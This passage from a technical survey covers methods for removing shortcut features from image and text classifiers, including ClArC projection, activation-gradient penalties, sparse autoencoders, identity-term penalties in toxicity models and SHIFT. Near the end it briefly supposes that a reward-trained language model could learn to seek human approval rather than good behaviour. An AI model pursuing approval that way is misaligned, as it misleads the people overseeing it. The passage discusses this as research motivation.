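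A heatmap of the vector does not reliably show whether its direction is correct. Such a map attributes the product $a(x)\cdot v$, instead of a class score, to the pixels. For the timestamp, brightness and hidden-data shortcuts that Dreyer and colleagues added, every vector's map highlighted the shortcut, even though some of the vectors pointed in quite different directions.

### Projecting the shortcut out

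Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of correction methods built on these vectors. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced the first two members. Projective ClArC changes no weights through training. It replaces each activation $a$ by

$$a'=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the mean activation of images without the shortcut. The first term deletes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, and the second puts in the amount found in an average clean image.

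Take $v=(0.6,0.8)$, $a=(2,1)$ and $z=(1,0)$. The activation has $0.6\cdot2+0.8\cdot1=2.0$ units along $v$, while the clean mean has $0.6$. The correction subtracts the excess of 1.4 units:

$$a'=(2,1)-1.4\,(0.6,0.8)=(1.16,\,-0.12).$$

The new activation has 0.6 units along $v$, and the part at right angles to $v$ is unchanged. Every image now has 0.6 units along $v$, so later layers can't use this direction to tell images apart. If the next layer is linear, one can build the correction into its weights, so the corrected network runs as fast as the original.

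This works perfectly only if everything else the network represents is at right angles to $v$. Suppose a real feature has the direction $(1,0)$, so that its cosine with $v$ is 0.6. With $z$ set to zero for simplicity, projection turns one unit of this feature into $(0.64,-0.48)$. A later layer that measures the feature along its original direction then receives 36% less of it, even in images without the shortcut.

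Anders and colleagues tested projection on a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions with 82.15% accuracy. The model partly relied on coloured patches as a sign of a harmless naevus. They simulated this shortcut by adding $v$ to the activations of every image. At layer 10, a late layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of naevus from 0.51 to 0.94. Projection returned these probabilities to about 0.96 and 0.52.

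These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the test adds and then removes the same vector. Even a vector unrelated to patches would pass to some extent. When Anders and colleagues worked on the raw pixels, adding the vector lowered the probability of naevus to 0.00, so it didn't represent a sign of naevi, yet projection still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. They recognised the problem and checked the vectors with heatmaps, but a later comparison by Dreyer and colleagues showed that a plausible heatmap doesn't guarantee the right direction. The experiment by Anders and colleagues on coloured digits is better evidence, because they coloured the test images instead of adding the vector to them. Projection made the network more accurate on these images, while projecting out a random direction made it much less accurate.

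### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the shortcut. In an ImageNet network, Anders and colleagues found that simple shortcuts with a fixed position, such as the outline of a laptop lid, had clearer vectors in layer 4. Mannequin heads, which often appear with stoles, vary in position and pose, and the vector singled them out much better in layer 10. Early layers respond to local patterns, and only later layers respond similarly to a head wherever it appears.

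Projection in a poorly chosen layer can remove the wrong feature. Some of the stole pictures had rounded corners, which the network used as a shortcut. Projection in layer 4 reduced the relevance of the corners, but in layer 10 it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. All the pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the example images didn't determine which of the two features the vector should represent. Changing the layer can't fully solve that problem, but finding or making images with rounded corners and different clothes can.

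Nobody has a dependable rule for choosing the layer. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout but noted that this might not always be best. If the shortcut can be pasted into clean images, a practical approach is to compute vectors at several layers and compare each with the change in activations that pasting causes at that layer.

### Retraining with the shortcut added

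Projection suppresses a feature without letting the network learn a replacement. The second method, augmentative ClArC, uses the same formula with a different $z$, the mean activation of images that have the shortcut. If that mean is $(3,2)$, it has 3.4 units along $v$, and the activation $(2,1)$ becomes $(2.84,2.12)$. The method makes this change to the activations of a random share of images from all classes during a short period of further training. The component along $v$ is then only weakly related to the class, so the later layers learn to rely on other features. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, because $v$ would no longer represent the shortcut if they changed.

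Anders and colleagues first tried the idea directly on the pixels. They trained networks on handwritten digits in which 20% of the images of one class had a distinctive colour. All the networks were about 99% accurate on similar data, but when every test digit had that colour, some fell to about 10% accuracy, meaning they put nearly every digit in one class. After further training with coloured digits from every class, all the networks were almost as accurate on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

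On 100 ImageNet classes, the benefit of correction depended on how much the network had relied on the shortcut. Taking a watermark of Chinese characters from pictures of cartons and pasting it into other training images made the network clearly more accurate on watermarked images. Accuracy on images with a jigsaw pattern across the whole picture had nearly collapsed, and correction brought it back to about 50%. A small watermark from pictures of garbage trucks had hardly affected accuracy, and correction made little difference. Accuracy on the original images did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

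When they added vectors to internal activations instead, they got larger gains but again measured them with the same vectors. This matters for the ocarina class, for example, where the corrected network withstood the added vector well but its attribution maps still assigned relevance to much of the coloured pattern the vector was supposed to represent.

### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

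Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, moves the gradient penalty from the pixels to the activations. Let $\tilde f(a)$ be the output that the later layers compute from activation $a$. The method adds this term to the usual loss during a short period of retraining:

$$L_{\text{RR}}=\big(\nabla_a\tilde f(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when a small step along the shortcut direction $v$ doesn't change the output. The network can still use everything at right angles to $v$, even if it comes from the same pixels. The penalty needs gradients only for the layers after the chosen one, so it added about 20% to VGG-16's training time, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

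When a network has several class scores, adding them up before taking the gradient can hide the shortcut. If a step along $v$ raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum doesn't change. For each image, Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each score by a randomly chosen $+1$ or $-1$ before adding them. In this example, the penalty is 0 when the signs agree and 16 when they differ, so it averages 8, which is the sum of the squared sensitivities, $2^2+(-2)^2$.

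They compared the methods on three networks and four shortcuts. Besides the brightened X-rays, they hid data almost invisibly in the least significant bits of skin images and put timestamps on ImageNet photographs. The fourth shortcut was already present in CelebA portraits, where collars are associated with hair that isn't blond. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean test images, then on test images with the shortcut.

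| Shortcut and network | Uncorrected | Pixel gradient penalty | Projection | Augmentation | Penalty along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden data, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
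| Hidden data, EfficientNet | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| Collar, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

The penalty along $v$ gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and shortcut, and tied with projection in the other. Its advantage over the pixel penalty was large for brightness and small for collars, which have a clear location that a mask can cover. Projection needs no further training and nearly matched the penalty along $v$ on brightened X-rays with VGG-16, but it was unpredictable. It reduced EfficientNet's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

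The penalty also lowered accuracy on the same clean skin images by up to 5.5 points. These results come from the paper that proposes the penalty, and three of the four shortcuts were artificial. Delzer and Bender have since included the penalty in their independent comparison of correction methods.

To measure how much the model still relied on the shortcut, Dreyer and colleagues computed the share of images with the shortcut for which a step along $v$ raises the class score. A value near 0.5 suggests that the direction has no consistent effect. For a ResNet-18, the penalty lowered this share from 1.00 to 0.55 for the timestamp but only to 0.76 for the hidden data. The measure ignores the size of the effect, so it can be 0.5 even when the step strongly raises the score for half the images and strongly lowers it for the rest.

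Like the pixel penalty, this penalty constrains gradients only at individual points, so a network could satisfy it and still use the shortcut, as in the tanh example.

### Classes that need the feature

A feature can be a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. The timestamps in the ImageNet experiment pushed the network towards "tench", a kind of fish, but digital clocks also display glowing digits. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the timestamp direction by projection or augmentation, accuracy dropped noticeably for digital clocks and other classes that use similar features. The gradient penalty can avoid this by applying only to the score of a single class. Penalising only the "tench" score left the accuracy of the related classes intact.

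Bareeva and colleagues proposed a way to limit the damage without retraining, which they call reactive correction. The network first processes an image as usual. A rule then decides which shortcuts, if any, to correct, and the later layers run a second time with the projection for those shortcuts:

$$a'=\begin{cases}\text{projection of }a & \text{if the rule selects a shortcut,}\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

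Two rules for when to apply the correction have been tested. One applies it when the network predicts a class associated with the shortcut. For example, if a classifier relies on striped hurdles to recognize horses, this rule removes the hurdle direction when the classifier predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra", where stripes are good evidence. The other rule applies the correction when a separate detector finds the shortcut in the image. The rule could also depend on whether the shortcut has a high attribution, on whether the prediction falls into a cluster that people have judged to be faulty, or on an expert's decision.

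Bareeva and colleagues report that reactive projection did less damage than constant projection on the computer-drawn birds and on ISIC skin images, while keeping reliance on the shortcuts low. The class rule still applies the correction to an image of a horse in an open field with no hurdle. The detector rule avoids this, but any hurdle that the detector misses keeps its full influence. Neither rule improves the vector $v$, so when the correction does apply, it still removes any part of a real feature that lies along $v$.

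A vector computed from one class may also fit other classes badly. Anders and colleagues found this in a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces with 94.02% accuracy and treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. Few women in the data wore collars, so the researchers computed the vector only from pictures of men. In those pictures it responded mostly to collars, but also to uncovered ears. In pictures of women it was less precise, and in one it responded to the shape of long hair. Projection in layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the mistakes on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the correct predictions for men and 0.9% of those for women into mistakes. Overall accuracy fell because the network had originally made far more correct predictions than mistakes.

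### Neurons that mix the shortcut with real evidence

The ears and the blue stole suggest that networks don't always store a shortcut separately from the features around it. Le and colleagues examined this by making a Grad-CAM map for each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, keeping the strongly highlighted region, and measuring the share of it that lay on the shortcut. In a ResNet-18, the neurons' average shares over 50 skin images ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons at the top of the range consistently responded to the coloured patch, and those at the bottom to the lesion. Many in the middle switched between the two depending on the image.

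Switching off the neurons with a share above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the worst group, only from 37% to 40%. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues searched the whole network for connections that it needed only for benign images with a patch, and removed them. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to 45%, but accuracy on malignant lesions without one fell from 57% to 49%. The patch now made less difference to accuracy, but the removed connections had also helped the network recognise cancer.

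Vision transformers were harder to correct this way. Their neurons' maps were more spread out, and Le and colleagues found no clear set of neurons devoted to the shortcut. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's coarse maps can make a specialised neuron look mixed. But the attention weights, which show how strongly one image patch draws on another, also linked parts of the lesion to the coloured patch in some layers.

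A network's worst-group accuracy can improve while the shortcut remains in its representation. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group. In the ResNet-18, it raised worst-group accuracy on skin images from 37% to 71%, but the average share of the neurons' highlighted regions that lay on the patch only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The last layer had learned to combine the same features differently. Training a new classifier on those features could bring the shortcut back.

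### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Ideally each number in the list stands for a single feature, even if the original neurons mix several. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 ESANN conference, use this to correct image classifiers:

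1. Record the activations $x_i$ of the last layer before the classifier for the $M$ training images.
2. Train the autoencoder with the loss
$$\frac1M\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_i\sum_j|h_{ij}|,$$
where $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of hidden neuron $j$. The second term keeps most hidden activations near zero.
3. On a small labelled set, compute the correlation between each hidden neuron's activation and the presence of the shortcut.
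4. Set the neurons with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activations, and pass them to the unchanged classifier.

Switching off an autoencoder neuron can do less damage to real features than projection, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the shortcut has the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and a real feature has the direction $(1,0)$. An image with one unit of each has the activation $(1.6,0.8)$. Switching off the first original neuron would remove parts of both features. Projecting out the shortcut gives $(0.64,-0.48)$, which damages the real feature. If the autoencoder has one hidden neuron for each feature, switching off the shortcut neuron leaves all of the real feature, $(1,0)$. This depends on the autoencoder finding the two directions. If the features nearly always occur together in the training images, a single hidden neuron may represent both.

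Ahsan and colleagues switched off 1% of the hidden neurons. Their comparison includes deep feature reweighting and subsampling, which discards images until all groups are the same size and trains on the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Autoencoder, 25 / 200 | Reweighting, 25 / 200 | Subsampling, 25 / 200 |
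|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |

The autoencoder's advantage is clearest on skin lesions with a ResNet-50 and few labels. With 200 labels per group, reweighting came within two points of it on both ResNet-50 tasks. On AlexNet, an older and simpler network, both other methods beat the autoencoder with 200 labels, and on Waterbirds they also beat it with 25. Differences of a point or two mean little because each group in the test set had only 100 images, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about four points. This is far more than the variation between most training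 runs, which the paper reports as less than one point.

The method also worked with labelled images from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without a patch. With 25 images of each, the ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch. This is useful because clinics are least likely to have images from that group. One class is enough for the same reason that a concept activation vector can come from one class. When the diagnosis is constant, a neuron that only encodes the diagnosis has no systematic correlation with the patch.

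Accuracy rose sharply when the first few neurons were switched off, then stayed level until more than 70% of them were off. Users therefore don't have to tune what percentage to switch off. Ahsan and colleagues take the result as a sign that the shortcut and the real features are well separated, but it could also mean that the classifier needs very few of the hidden neurons, whichever ones those are. The paper doesn't report what happens when the same number of randomly chosen neurons are switched off, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

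The ranking may also miss some neurons that respond to a shortcut. As the paper describes it, the method switches off neurons whose activation rises with the shortcut. A patch is either present or absent, but Waterbirds images without water show land instead. If the label marks water, neurons that respond to land have a negative correlation and stay on, so the network could still use land as evidence for a landbird. Ranking by the absolute value of the correlation would include these neurons.

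## Shortcuts in text classifiers and language models

A shortcut in text is often a single word, such as "edu" in the 20 Newsgroups experiment, and a word is easier to mark than a patch in a photograph. Deciding whether the word is irrelevant is harder, because that depends on the words around it. The word "Muslim" doesn't make a comment hateful by itself, but it is important for judging whether an insult next to it is aimed at Muslims.

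Text models split their input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient method therefore gives one score per number in the embedding, and the analyst has to choose how to combine these into one score for the token.

Some shortcuts depend on several tokens together. Film reviews often contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", and sentiment classifiers can learn to rely on the rating and largely ignore the rest of the review. None of the four tokens in this rating reveals the sentiment alone, and they have to appear in this order.

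Other shortcuts depend on how two texts are related. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to answer "follows" when the sentences share many words, although "the lawyer thanked the doctor" doesn't imply "the doctor thanked the lawyer". *UNMASK* (2026) tested this on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. Three versions of the overlap pattern were present in 26% to 89% of the training pairs and had average causal effects of 11 to 15 percentage points. Models of both tested architectures relied on them. A token map might highlight the shared words, but it can't show that the model is responding to the overlap rather than to the words themselves. The edit-and-compare test can show this, for example by replacing shared words with synonyms.

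### Which attribution methods find a planted word

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, limited their test to shortcuts that highlighted words can show. They planted three kinds in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

- Single token: an invented token determines the label.
- Token in context: an invented token determines the label only if a second one is also present.
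- Ordered pair: two invented tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They copied examples from the original data, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the rule. These examples increased the size of each dataset by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some real examples without changing the label, so that the token alone would not predict the label.

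Next they checked that the models had learned the rule. On test sets in which every example contained the shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The shortcut tokens could therefore serve as the ground truth for judging attribution methods. Precision is the share of the shortcut's $k$ tokens that a method ranks among its top $k$, where $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others.

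The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets for two models, BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a transformer trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned for the task. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text token by token. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table uses the settings that did best overall for each model.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
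|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half the tokens of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but fewer than half of them in BERT. A method's score on single-token shortcuts also did not reliably predict its score on other types. With the LSTM on the longer film reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 for the single token but 0.35 for the token in context.

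Some of these differences arise because averaging the components of a token's gradient can give a score near zero to a token that strongly affects the output. For example, the gradient $(3,-3)$ has a mean of 0 but a length of 4.2. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

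Another possible reason for the poor result of gradient times input is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. Lengthening the vector then has little effect on the output, and this effect is exactly what gradient times input measures. If $f(cx)=f(x)$ for every positive $c$, then

$$x\cdot\nabla f(x)=0,\qquad \nabla f(cx)=\tfrac1c\,\nabla f(x).$$

All the gradients on the path from a zero baseline then point in the same direction, so integrated gradients must rank the tokens as gradient times input does. In the experiment, the two methods did have identical precision on BERT with a zero baseline. Changing the baseline to BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, raised precision on most of the datasets.

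These results come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were also easier to find than most real shortcuts, since they were new to the vocabulary and completely determined the label. Precision doesn't measure false alarms. The length of the gradient is never negative, so it can't show which class a token supports.

### Penalising identity terms

Toxicity classifiers often treat the name of a social group as a sign of abuse, because in the training data such names appear disproportionately in abusive comments. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, of which 9.7% were toxic. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085. They then trained it again with the loss

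$$L=\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}a_i^2,$$

where $I$ contains the identity terms in the comment and $a_i$ is the integrated-gradients attribution of term $i$. The probabilities for the two sentences became 0.141 and 0.144.

As in the tanh example, a network could have a flat gradient at every real sentence and still depend on an identity term. Integrated gradients are more likely to detect this dependence because they follow the output from the baseline to the word. Ghitu and colleagues extended R4, their remedy for this problem, to BERT.

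Ordinary test comments contain few false positives, so Liu and Avci also used templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful", filled in with different identity terms. They measured how unevenly the errors fell on the terms:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_{t}\big|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\big|,$$

where FPR is the overall false-positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the model calls toxic, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the rate for sentences with term $t$. The table gives false positives and missed toxic comments as shares of all test comments that contain an identity term.

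| Training | F1, all comments | False positives | Missed toxic comments | Gap on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 2.77 |
| Identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.01 |

Replacing every identity term with the same token necessarily closes the gap, but it made the model miss more toxic comments. The penalty nearly closed the gap without making the model miss more of them. A gap of zero only means that errors fall equally on all terms, and a model that labelled every template toxic would also score zero. But the penalised model separated toxic from harmless templates better than ordinary training did, with an AUC of 0.952 compared with 0.885.

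The penalty increased training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes, or to 6 minutes with fewer steps in the integral. Fine-tuning an already trained model with the penalty for two passes also worked, although the model then missed slightly more toxic comments. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their method discourages the network from using an identity term even when the term itself is the insult.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to keep the useful combinations. They collected 25 identity terms from the highest-weighted words of a simple linear classifier, then fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the squared attribution of these terms. Their attribution method, sampling and occlusion, is

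$$\phi(w)=E\big[s(x)-s(x\text{ without }w)\big],$$

where $s$ is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". The average is over versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the words near $w$.

A small example shows why rewriting the context matters. Let $b=1$ if a sentence names a group, $d=1$ if a dehumanising word stands beside the name, and let the score be $s=ub+vbd$ with $u=2$ and $v=3$. Plain occlusion of the group name gives 2 in a harmless sentence and 5 in a hateful one. Both values are zero only if $u=v=0$, so the penalty also shrinks $v$, the weight on the combination of name and dehumanising word. If a tenth of the rewritten contexts contain a dehumanising word, sampling and occlusion gives $u+0.1v=2.3$ in either sentence. Training can bring this to zero by lowering $u$ to $-0.3$ and leaving $v$ at 3. The group name then lowers the score slightly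 in a harmless sentence and raises it by 2.7 in a hateful one.

The training data came from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues used New York Times articles that contain the identity terms and assumed that none of the articles was hate speech. The false-positive rate is the share of these articles that a model classified as hateful.

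| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: false positives | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Penalty, plain occlusion | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| Penalty, sampling and occlusion, weak | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Penalty, sampling and occlusion, strong | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

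On Gab, the strong penalty more than halved the false-positive rate, and F1 dropped by an amount well within the variation over ten runs. Deleting the terms reduced false positives about as much, but the model then found only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the penalised model. It is less certain that sampling and occlusion is better than plain occlusion. Its F1 was about 2.5 points higher on Gab and 1 point higher on Stormfront, with almost the same false-positive rates.

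### Training on human rationales

If nobody knows which words to penalise, people can mark the words that support each label, and training can push the model's attributions towards these marked words, called rationales. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined whether this helps on data from other sources. They trained a transformer, BigBird-Base, on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on restaurant reviews from Yelp and long film reviews (Movies). For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI.

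The experiments compared three attribution methods and six losses. The absolute-error loss pushes marked words towards a score of 1 and all others towards 0. The order loss only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one. The results below are averages over three runs, given as accuracy for the reviews and F1 for MNLI.

| Attribution and loss | SST (familiar) | Yelp | Movies | MNLI |
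|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Gradient times input, order | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 40.9 |

Accuracy on familiar reviews hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have shown almost none of these differences. On new sources, rationales could help or harm. The order loss gave the highest score on MNLI but reduced accuracy on Movies by five points. The learned extractor, a separate model trained to predict which words matter, was often worse than using no rationales. Joshi and colleagues suggest this is because they trained it only for agreement with people and accuracy on the task, not for faithfulness. Its highlights could match the human ones without reflecting how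 the classifier reached its answer.

The size of the gains is uncertain because accuracy on Movies with labels alone had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than the gain from either successful method. Better accuracy on new sources also isn't direct evidence that the model relies less on a shortcut.

Contrast sets come closer to testing this. People edit test examples in ways that may change the correct label, and the model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. On IMDb film reviews, training with gradient times input and the absolute-error loss raised the share of sets classified correctly from 73.9% to 81.5%. On natural language inference, it made almost no difference (16.8% and 17.5%), even though the same training had improved the MNLI score.

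Training a sentiment classifier may not require marking words in every example. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the rationales for individual examples with general lists of positive and negative words, the IMDb score rose to 83.5%. The word lists did less well on tests of specific skills, such as handling typing errors, where only one combination of method and loss beat training on labels alone.

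They also timed the annotators, who took 110 seconds to mark the rationale in a review and 141 seconds to label a new review. They conclude that half an hour spent on rationales helps about as much as 24 hours spent on labels. But an annotator can mark only 16 rationales in half an hour. Adding these to 1,000 labelled reviews raised the score on the IMDb contrast set from 71.8% to 72.2%, a gain far smaller than the variation between runs. Adding 48 hours of new labels instead raised it to 77.1%.

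### SHIFT: switching off features that a person rejects

All these corrections act on words, but a shortcut such as gender can appear in a biography through names, pronouns and many subtler choices of language. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead edit the features inside a language model. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), uses sparse autoencoders like those in the image experiments, but a person chooses which features to switch off, so it needs no labels for the shortcut. The autoencoders write each internal activation as

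$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i+b+\epsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person look at each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
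3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still off.

The exact effect of a feature in step 1 is the change in the loss $m$ when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with integrated gradients:

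$$m(f_i=0)-m\;\approx\;-f_i\cdot\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\Big|_{\alpha f_i},$$

with $N=10$ points between zero and the actual activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the average gradient is $-0.3$, switching it off should raise the loss by 0.6. The classifier was therefore using the feature to get the right answer. In step 2, the person sees the passages that activate the feature most and the words that it makes the model more likely to produce.

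The test used short professional biographies and Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the classifier could fit the data by learning either one. Step 1 found 67 features with a large effect. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

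The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
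| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier whose only input is how closely the model's representation matches a set of chosen concepts. SHIFT did better, and with further training its classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The further training used the same male professors and female nurses as before, but with most of the gender features off, the classifier improved without relying on gender again.

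The rows where gender labels guided the choice show what the autoencoder and the person each added. Switching off ordinary neurons worked much less well, even when they were chosen using labels, and hardly any of the neurons had a meaning that a person could judge. When autoencoder features were chosen using labels, overall accuracy matched SHIFT's, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. The features chosen this way were those with the greatest effect on gender accuracy, and some may also have carried information about profession that a person would have kept.

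Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works without knowing the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they judged the features on data they had themselves arranged around gender. Someone without that knowledge might have kept more of the 55 features. The unexplained part $\epsilon$, between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, could also carry gender, and nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the circuit analysis on the same biographies and model with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, which may leave less unexplained.

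### From small classifiers to large language models

Some recent work uses attribution to find problems rather than to correct them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies whether attributions can help choose which words to change when using the edit-and-compare test to check a model for brittle behaviour.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) includes a correction, but it attributes behaviour to stages of training instead of words. On a collection of comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups, it identified the stages that did the most to make the model predict the group, then retrained the model without them. The retrained model was less likely to predict the group.

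Much less evidence supports correction through attributions to words or internal features at the scale of today's large language models. The experiments with identity terms, rationales and biographies used small classifiers, and many current models are more than a thousand times the size of Pythia-70M. A larger model may spread a shortcut over far more features than a person can judge. Training the autoencoders also takes more compute for larger models, although developers can reuse them once trained.

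The same uncertainty applies to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues give this as a reason for developing SHIFT. If human approval and good behaviour always coincide in the training data, the labels can't determine which of the two a model learns to pursue. The biographies are a small example of the same problem, but gender is much easier to recognise in a list of features than a tendency to seek approval would be.

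## Whether a better map means a better model

People who train a model on its attributions hope that if the map highlights the right region, the model will also rely on that region. The main objection is that training can improve the map while the model keeps using the shortcut, as with the tag in the tanh example.

An attribution map is plausible when it agrees with what people think should matter, and faithful when it agrees with what actually drives the model's output. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, a map that highlights the lungs is plausible but not faithful, because a faithful map would highlight the tag. A loss that compares the map with an annotation mask directly rewards plausibility, so it corrects the model only to the extent that the map remains faithful during training.

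### An experiment with planted shortcuts

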